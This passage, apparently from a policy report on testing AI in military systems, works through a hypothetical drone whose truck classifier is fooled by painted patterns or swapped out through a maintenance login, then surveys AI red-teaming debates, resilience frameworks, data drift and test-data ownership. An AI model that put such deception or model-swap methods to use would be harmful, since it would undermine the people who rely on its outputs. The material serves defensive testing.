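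| What the observers record | Painted trucks | Replaced model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's starting point | Captured drone, no network access | Maintenance login |
| Time to detect | 40 minutes, as a suspected camera fault | Not detected in three hours |
| Time to resume work without the deceived model | 90 minutes after the first painted truck | 20 minutes after the staff revealed the attack |
| Time to a working model | 19 days, for retraining and new tests | The same 20 minutes |
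| Military trucks reported | 30 of 60 (50 percent) | 4 of 20 (20 percent) |

The paint was noticed within an hour but took almost three weeks to overcome, while the replaced model went unnoticed and was easy to repair. The two problems need different fixes. The program office can add the missing file check to prevent model swaps, and the unit can practice working without the boxes in case an enemy uses paint.

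The operators found 50 percent of the trucks during the paint attack, but 70 percent in the run with the boxes off, so they did worse with the deceived AI than with no AI. During the attack, they reported 22 of the 24 trucks with boxes, but only 8 of the 36 without them. The boxes seem to have drawn their attention away from the rest of the picture.

Testers can work out when the crew should turn the boxes off. Let *m* be the share of trucks that the software marks. If operators report 92 percent of marked trucks and 22 percent of unmarked ones, the share they report is

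0.92*m* + 0.22(1 − *m*)

This equals 70 percent when *m* is about 0.69, so the boxes help only while the software marks more than about two thirds of the trucks. But during a real flight, nobody knows how many it has missed. The unit could check by driving one of its own trucks past the drone, but that truck would not carry the enemy's pattern, so the software would probably mark it as usual.

The red team tried only to hide trucks, so the test provides no evidence about an attack that makes the software mark a school bus as a military truck. That error could be worse than a missed truck, and the threat description should state whether the enemy would want to cause it.

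### The dispute over AI red teaming

Outside weapons testing, people use "AI red teaming" for very different activities. In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to test eight large language models, mainly by typing prompts meant to make them misbehave. CSET noted that some experts thought this was closer to stress testing than to cyber red teaming. The exercise also left out AI systems that do not accept written prompts, which would include the drone's classifier. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found it still unclear what the term meant and how the practice related to older red teaming.

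The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, wants AI red teaming to be part of established software testing. *AI Red Teaming*, a November 2024 post by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, argues that AI is not too different from traditional software for this, since traditional software can also be deadly and unpredictable. A flaw in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths in 1986, and in 2021 a change of a few bytes in the data sent to a popular web server could give an attacker control of the computer running it. The post concludes that testers will need new tools for AI but not a separate process, which would waste time and money.

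DoD's experience supports including attacks on AI in the existing operational tests, since cyber results gained their influence through those tests. A separate office for testing attacks on AI would have to build that influence from scratch.

Spring and Bawa's comparison is weaker for repairs. The Therac-25 flaw was hard to find, but programmers could remove it from the code once they understood it. Nobody can remove a classifier's weakness to painted patterns that way. Spring and Bawa also define AI red teaming as third-party evaluation of safety and security, which does not require testers to imitate an enemy. A laboratory could meet this definition by running a standard set of questions, which no cyber red team would accept as an adversarial assessment.

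Sinha and colleagues accept much of CISA's position and call AI red teaming an evolution of cyber red teaming. They also want testers to begin with a realistic enemy and written rules of engagement, which CISA's position does not require. All 99 AI red team papers in the review they used included an attack on an AI component, but none reported planning the engagement beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting ordinary software. Researchers can publish a new attack on a model more easily than a routine password theft, so the papers may exaggerate how much AI and cyber red teaming differ in practice. In 2026 SEI still faulted red teaming of generative AI, compared with cyber red teaming, for concentrating on the model instead of the system and for not connecting its findings to real harm.

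Cyber teams are also used to reporting what they find to the people who must act on it. Researchers once found a way to extract training data from an OpenAI model and reported it to OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same weakness, according to Sinha and colleagues, who think better coordination might have prevented that. Military AI programs could easily repeat the mistake, because secrecy already keeps weapons programs from sharing information about their flaws.

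The paper also presents the opposing view, that software and AI are fundamentally different. People who hold this view want separate centers for reporting AI weaknesses and separate rules for those who look for them. They worry that cyber methods will impose the wrong structure while AI is changing quickly. But separate tests would have a serious drawback for weapons, because one team could find that the drone's classifier works and another that its network is acceptable, while nobody notices that a shared password lets an intruder replace the classifier. Supporters of separate treatment are more persuasive about what happens after the test, since rules that assume flaws can be patched quickly suit AI badly.

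In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that both fields have narrowed the idea of red teaming. They trace it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy, and describe it as a way of challenging a plan's assumptions. Testing a finished model comes too late to do this, so they want red teams to begin by asking whether a project needs AI at all. An operational test agency could not easily ask that, because it receives a weapon after the decision to build it. The analysts who map attack surfaces during early development are better placed to ask.

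At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants from universities, government and industry acknowledged that AI red teaming had no best practices. CSET's account of the discussion (2025) described problems with measurement, scope, transparency and incentives. Red team results show how a system performed at one time under particular conditions, but companies and officials often treat them as a guarantee. CSET suggested testing a model with and without its safeguards to show what the safeguards contribute. Similarly, the run with the drone's boxes switched off shows what the AI contributes to the mission.

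Weapons testers can identify a failure more easily than the workshop's participants, who had trouble deciding what counts as one in a general chatbot. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* notes that automated tools cannot make that decision, and describes judges spending a whole weekend evaluating reports by hand at a public event. A military unit has a mission and usually a required level of performance, so testers can tell that an attack did harm if, for example, it cuts the share of trucks reported from 85 to 50 percent.

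### Frameworks that join AI and cyber testing

In the drone example, the crew has to manage for 19 days before it receives a better model. A project sponsored by the Pentagon's developmental test office focuses on periods like this. Researchers at Virginia Tech wanted to help program offices plan tests of whether an AI-enabled system can keep working after its performance drops. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a network of universities that does research for DoD, describes the project in its *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (FAIREST, 2026).

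They derived eight kinds of requirement that testers can check:

- detecting that performance has dropped;
- finding the cause;
- responding to it;
- evaluating the possible responses;
- the operators' confidence in them;
- the operators' readiness to use them;
- assurance that the response will work when the crew carries it out;
- testing again afterwards.

Much of the list comes from earlier work on cyber attacks. Beling (2021), who first led FAIREST, had proposed seven groups of measures for cyber resilience: sensing, isolation, options, evaluation, confidence, readiness and execution. The first seven FAIREST requirements follow almost the same order, and the eighth adds retesting. Beling's measures included the speed and accuracy of detection, the number of fallback options for each kind of loss, and whether operators chose among them consistently. Testers could use all of these on the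 drone, and would find, for example, that the crew had only one fallback and took 90 minutes to adopt it.

FAIREST extends these cyber measures to AI failures from any cause. Its researchers also drafted a classification of disturbances that includes both deliberate attacks and causes that involve no enemy, such as a change in the data the system receives. Covering both is useful because a crew that sees trucks the system has not marked will not know at first whether the cause is enemy paint or the weather.

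The researchers have tried the method in a simulation of a vehicle finding a safe route through a minefield. The strategy based on FAIREST hit fewer mines than a model whose performance had degraded. This is a modest result, because almost any sensible fallback should beat a failing model. A simulation also cannot show how a tired crew would respond to an actual enemy. A stronger trial would use real operators, let a red team choose its own attack, and compare the method with the crew's ordinary backup procedures.

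Lanus's TRAITES framework applies earlier, when testers decide which risks to test. It sorts risks by the type of learning algorithm, the task, the stage of the system's life and how the AI interacts with people and other equipment, then matches them with test methods. Lanus's example is cognitive electronic warfare, in which software learns to recognize and counter an enemy's radio signals. SEI's 2026 presentation combines wargaming with STPA-Sec, a security analysis that starts with unacceptable mission losses and works back to how they might occur. This combination is similar to the Cyber Table Top that developmental testers already use, and it would address SEI's complaint that red teams neglect real harm.

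These projects can help testers plan, but none supplies a trained red team or a validated threat. Existing cyber units could provide some of the people. Martinez spoke for the Air Force's 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron at a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published. He expected resilience testing to become part of future AI requirements, but warned that DoD usually takes two to three years to accept, fund and explore a new concept.

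## Testing AI properties that depend on data

The hypothetical drone missed the painted trucks because an enemy had worked out how to deceive its software. The software could also miss trucks without an enemy, if the unit moved from a desert to a forest or the developer retrained the model and made it worse. Cybersecurity testing is a weaker precedent for these failures, because cyber testers learned to record who attacked, with what skill and for how long. A commander could not tell from those records that the software had been trained on few examples of trucks under trees.

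*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the full report of the National Academies' Air Force study, bases its lesson about retraining partly on Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to use AI to pick out objects in drone video.

In one respect these failures are easier to test for than hacking, because a forest, unlike a hacker, does not search for the model's weak points. If testers could choose trucks at random from the conditions the drone will meet, they could use the same statistics for the drone as for a generator. The hard part is finding out what those conditions will be and how closely the test pictures resemble them.

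### One average, two terrains

Suppose the drone's software marks 95 percent of the trucks it films in desert and 70 percent of those in forest. The test range is mostly desert, so 90 percent of the trucks in the test drive through desert. The software's overall score is

0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 70 = 92.5 percent

The unit then deploys to a region where 60 percent of the trucks drive through forest, and the score becomes

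0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × 70 = 80 percent

The software misses 20 of every 100 trucks instead of 7.5, even though both scores are correct and nobody has altered the software or tried to fool it.

In the earlier drone test, operators reported 92 percent of the trucks the software marked and 22 percent of the ones it missed. At those rates, the unit would report about 87 percent of all trucks on the test range and 78 percent in the deployment. That meets its requirement of 75 percent, but the unit would fall short if more than about 77 percent of the trucks were in forest. These estimates are probably optimistic, since trees hide trucks from people too.

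A test report that gave only the 92.5 percent would not have let anyone foresee the drop. The same average could come from software that marks every truck in desert and only 25 percent in forest, which would score 55 percent in the deployment. It could also come from software that marks about 92 percent in desert and all of them in forest, which would score 97 percent. To forecast the deployment, testers need:

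- a separate detection rate for each terrain, which means that somebody has to record the terrain in every test picture;
- the share of trucks in each terrain where the unit is going, which mission planners may know and a program office probably won't;
- enough trucks in each terrain to measure the rate;
- some reason to think that the test forest looks like the real one.

Testers can fix the shortage of forest trucks without using more trucks if they anticipate it. With 200 trucks, a test that is 90 percent desert includes only 20 in forest. If the software marks 14 of them, a 95 percent interval for the forest rate runs from about 48 to 85 percent. Even if the desert rate were known exactly, the forecast for the deployment would run from 67 to 89 percent. Splitting the same 200 trucks evenly between the terrains would narrow the forecast to between 74 and 85 percent.

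It is harder to tell whether the tested forest resembles the one where the unit will deploy. If the testers filmed pine woods in summer and the unit deploys among bare trees in winter, the 70 percent rate no longer applies, and reweighting the terrains will not correct it. The test left out cities, so there is no rate to weight for them. Terrain may even be the wrong category, since the software might depend on shadows and fail as badly in a desert at dusk as in a forest at noon.

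### When the developer retrains the model

The obvious fix is to add forest pictures and retrain. Suppose the new version marks 88 percent of trucks in forest and 90 percent in desert. On the old test it would score 89.8 percent, down from 92.5, so an official who compared those two scores might reject it, even though its score in the deployment would rise from 80 percent to 88.8. Testers therefore have to update the test when the mission changes, as well as when the model does.

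Frequent retraining also gives a program many chances to pass by luck. Suppose testers approve any version that marks at least 180 of 200 trucks, and the developer submits five versions that each mark only 88 percent in the long run. Each has about a 23 percent chance of passing. If testers use fresh trucks each time, the chance that at least one of the five passes is about 72 percent. A program that retrains every month therefore needs a rule for repeated attempts, such as a larger test after each failure.

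AI updates could come much more often than monthly. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled that the Air Force used to upgrade some of its large software systems in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. He expected AI updates to arrive "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He thought combat units might need their own qualified AI testers in a war, because sending each update back to a central test facility would take too long.

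### How far the cyber methods reach

In a regression test of ordinary software, programmers can usually tell testers which parts changed, so the testers can concentrate on those parts and whatever connects to them. Retraining can alter every parameter in a model, so testers can't assume that any terrain, season or type of truck is unaffected. A computer can repeat the whole test on stored pictures with little effort, so cybersecurity testers' practice of automating repeat tests carries over well. But testers can't repeat flights with real trucks and operators for every version.

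A stored test also becomes less useful if the developer learns which pictures the model got wrong, because the next version may improve only on those pictures. A rule that calls for a retest only after a software change would not have required one after the move to the forest. Instruction 5000.98 helps because it lets managers and testers agree that a change of mission will trigger a new evaluation.

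Supply-chain assessment, which Behler asked testers to do in 2018, is the cybersecurity counterpart to asking about training data. For the drone, assessors would trace each batch of training pictures to its source. They might find deliberate corruption, careless labels or the public collection that nobody had vetted. But an honest supplier could have delivered a million genuine, accurately labeled pictures of trucks in the desert, and the software would still fail in the forest. Assessors check whether the pictures are what the supplier claims, so somebody also has to check whether they suit the place where the unit will fight. Good records of where and when each picture was taken would help with both checks.

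A configuration baseline records exactly which hardware, software and settings the testers examined. The drone's developer can freeze a version, number it and install nothing else until the next test. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), therefore goes too far, at least for the drone, when it argues that machine learning systems evolve continuously, "making fixed configurations for testing a thing of the past". Frequent changes make a baseline more useful, since without one nobody could tell which model a test report described. For AI, the baseline should also identify the training data and the test conditions. The drone has the same configuration in the forest as in the desert, so a traditional baseline would show no difference.

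Data from service are most useful for testing how the software copes with natural conditions. A capable enemy might hold back some methods until a war, but a year of ordinary flights would show fairly well how the software copes with trees and weather. The National Academies committee therefore wanted instruments on fielded AI systems to track their performance.

Operators in the field don't know the right answers. They can check the trucks the software marks, but a missed truck leaves no record unless somebody sees it. Software can compare incoming pictures with the training pictures and raise an alarm when they begin to differ. *DoD Manual 5000.101* requires a plan for this, and *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), lists a tool that measures the similarity and drift of data sets. An alarm shows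 that the pictures have changed, which is a reason to test again, but it doesn't measure how many trucks the software now misses.

A unit could measure that by driving its own truck past the drone. This check works well in a new forest, but it is nearly useless against enemy paint, because the unit's truck would not have the enemy's pattern. Suppose the crew makes 20 passes and reports a problem if the software misses the truck on four or more. If detection had fallen from 95 to 70 percent, the crew would catch the drop about 89 percent of the time. If nothing had changed, the crew would raise a false alarm less than 2 percent of the time. The passes need to vary in route, distance and light, because repeating the same pass 20 times would be closer to one test than to 20.

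### Who holds the training data

A company that builds a classifier usually collects or buys the training pictures and keeps them. DoD may have better pictures, taken by its own drones over the places where the classifier would be used, but secrecy can prevent it from giving them to the company. Testers need the company's pictures to check whether a test picture is new to the model, and DoD's to check whether it resembles the field. There may also be too little data. *Future State of TE of AI* (Pomales, 2022), a briefing from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, called the short supply of training data a critical gap that limits robust evaluation.

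The AI manual entitles testers to see the training data, but it doesn't change contracts that companies have already signed, and a company selling a finished commercial product may offer only the working model. DoD had the same problem when cyber requirements were in policy but missing from many contracts.

How much testers can learn depends on what the company shares:

| What the company shares | What testers can find out about the drone | What they still cannot find out |
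|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to the testers' pictures | Detection rates on those pictures | Whether the model trained on the same pictures |
| A record of where, when and in what conditions each training picture was taken | Which conditions the company left out | Whether the records and labels are accurate |
| The training pictures themselves | Wrong labels, and overlap with the test pictures | How the model behaves in conditions that nobody photographed |

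The middle row may be a reasonable compromise, because a company that treats its pictures as a trade secret might still agree to hand over a table of dates, places and conditions.

A contract for the drone could require the company to deliver that table with every version, let government testers inspect a random sample of pictures, and give notice before retraining the model. It could also state that the company will see only total scores from the testers' private pictures, not results for individual pictures. Like the contract clause for the command post, these terms are specific enough for a company to price.

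### What the test community has tried

The operational test director's office had no formal AI guidance when it held a workshop on 24 August 2023. Experts from across the Defense Department met to compare frameworks for testing AI and autonomous systems, and Tyler Cody and Laura Freeman of Virginia Tech presented theirs. The AI manual followed sixteen months later.

*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger study that produced the Virginia Tech framework, in which ten research organizations took part. Its section on AI surveys more than 200 academic papers, which mostly concern what the military calls developmental testing. Few cover what comes after testing the model, such as testing the whole system or maintaining it in service. The survey covers only published research, so it may miss what companies have learned but not published.

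The team wrote questions for each stage of an AI system's life, from planning to retirement, and a framework for judging the risks. The framework was largely untested, and the team recommended a testbed for trying both. In smaller experiments, the researchers tried to predict a classifier's errors from the combinations of conditions missing from its training data. They also found that software can learn useful categories from the data when nobody knows in advance which conditions matter. This could help if terrain is the wrong category for the drone, although a commander may not know how to use a category that has no plain description. Freeman and Kerr (2024) led a further year of the work.

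#### A test harness

A test harness is software that feeds inputs to a system and scores its outputs. Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, designed one for the operational test director. It connects a trained model, a set of test data and scoring software. Their seven requirements include reading common file formats, splitting and sampling data, querying a model, and working with scoring software that the user provides. A company could keep its model on its own computers and answer queries over a network, without showing testers the model's parameters.

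The prototype could load a model in one common format, load a data set and calculate standard scores. The researchers considered this fairly straightforward software engineering for a classifier. Such a tool would save testers work and prevent arguments about how to calculate a score. But the user has to supply the test data, so two agencies testing the same model with the same harness could still report scores of 92.5 and 80 percent.

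In the more useful experiment, the researchers generated artificial radio signals and described each one by properties such as frequency, bandwidth and strength relative to the noise. They divided each property's possible values into ranges and counted how many pairs of ranges, such as low frequency with weak signal, appeared in a data set. The set's coverage is the share of possible pairs that appear in it.

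They built two sets of 1.1 million signals each. One drew on the full range of values and had a coverage of 1.0, meaning every pair appeared. The other drew on narrower ranges and had a coverage of 0.175, even though the sets were the same size.

The researchers also measured the share of pairs in the test data that never appeared in the training data. The share was 0 when both sets came from the same region of possible signals. It was 1 when the test data came from a different region, and the classifier did worse there. Testers can use this measure to build an easy test, which shows whether the model learned what its developers taught it, or a hard one, which shows how it handles unfamiliar data.

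The drone's training pictures could be scored the same way. Suppose the relevant conditions are terrain (desert or forest), light (day or dusk) and distance (near or far). These make twelve possible pairs of conditions. If the company took its desert pictures in all conditions but its forest pictures only by day and at close range, the set contains ten of the twelve pairs, a coverage of 0.83. The missing pairs are forest at dusk and forest at long range, so the testers know to send the trucks into the forest and test at dusk and at long range. They could calculate the coverage from the company's table of conditions without seeing the pictures.

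A pair counts as covered if it appears in a single picture, and the coverage figure doesn't reflect how common the pair will be in deployment. Somebody also has to describe the properties of each real picture, whereas artificial signals come with an exact description. The simulated signals had only receiver noise added, so they leave out much of what happens to a real radio signal.

The researchers found large language models much harder to test, because the same model performs many tasks and may improve at one while getting worse at another. They did not separate the model from the larger system around it, and recommended that later work do so. They warned that companies will probably train on any public test, so they recommended that DoD build private test sets for each task.

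#### Pilots and later guidance

In February 2024, DoD and the company Scale AI began a pilot program to develop benchmarks (standard tasks and scores for comparing models) for defense uses. In March 2025, CNAS called for iterative testing that keeps pace with the technology. At the launch of the CNAS report, its author, Josh Wallin, described what happened when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) moved an AI dogfighting program from a simulator to a real aircraft.

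The program had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation. In the air, test pilots rode along and could switch it off, and they often did when it tried the novel maneuvers that had impressed its developers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the program stopped performing as it had in the simulator. Wallin attributed the problem at least partly to the pilots' lack of trust in it. In either case, the simulation had left out the safety pilot, whose presence turned out to matter. Wallin concluded that developers should involve operators long before operational testing.

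In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for a system to test AI models. The unit's announcement, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), called for continuously assessing new models against benchmarks for specific missions as companies release them. It also covered how well people and AI work together. Because the announcement is a request for proposals from industry, it is evidence of what officials want but not of what works.

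### Who should own the test data

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo by a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, makes the fullest argument for government ownership. It proposes that DoD lead benchmarking itself instead of relying on vendor-run pilots. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would keep a central collection of benchmarks and results, and companies would have to take part before they could win a contract. DoD would retest models after fielding to catch any decline, although the memo acknowledges that there is no consensus on how often.

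The fellow proposes adding $10 million to an existing testing and research budget of $10 million, and warns that evaluating an advanced model can cost millions. If one evaluation cost $2 million, the combined $20 million would pay for ten, with nothing left for staff. For the drone, running stored pictures through the model would cost very little, but sending trucks through forests and deserts in every season to produce those pictures would be expensive.

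The best evidence for using independent data sets is Virginia Tech's coverage experiment. It suggests that a company choosing its own test pictures could easily produce a flattering score without meaning to. But the experiment used artificial signals, and the benchmarking memo describes no trial in which a benchmark predicted how a system later performed in the field.

Others argue that limited access and cost will force testers to rely on much of the developer's own evidence and audit it. USD(R&E) considers comprehensive testing unrealistic and wants independent evidence at the points in development where it is most effective. The National Academies committee found that leaders commonly underestimate the time, people and money needed to modernize data systems, and that the Air Force had no service-wide cadre of AI experts. These are good reasons to doubt that the government can soon collect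 and maintain data for every AI program, but they don't show that audits would find what a developer had missed.

The Virginia Tech study developed statistical methods for combining results from contractors' tests with those from developmental, live fire and operational tests. In an invented example, a company reports that its software marked 850 of 1,000 trucks in forest, while the government's testers find that it marked 35 of 50. Adding the results together gives 84 percent, counting each of the company's trucks as a tenth of a truck gives 80 percent, and ignoring the company's test gives 70 percent. The result depends mainly on how far the evaluator trusts the company, which statistical methods cannot determine. With a gap this large, it would be better to find out how the two forests differed.

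The two positions are closer than they seem, because an audit needs some independent data and government testers cannot photograph everything. For the drone, a test agency could accept the company's desert results after checking a sample, then use the company's table of conditions to find the gaps and fly its own tests there. It should also fly a few trials in conditions that the table marks as well covered. If the company's records are wrong or omit a condition that matters, an auditor working only from those records will make the same mistake.

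Several programs need pictures of trucks in forests. A shared government collection would spread the cost, but no single program office has reason to build one alone. The collection would also be valuable to steal, and a company that obtained a copy could train its models on it.

How much independent data a program needs should depend on what the system does. Wallin worried that DoD would slow itself down by testing every AI system the same way, and contrasted a weapon with a system that handles personnel matters. For the personnel system, the developer's results and an occasional audit may be enough, since clerks can usually correct a mistake. If a commander fires missiles at what the drone marks, testers should have their own pictures of the place where the unit will operate.
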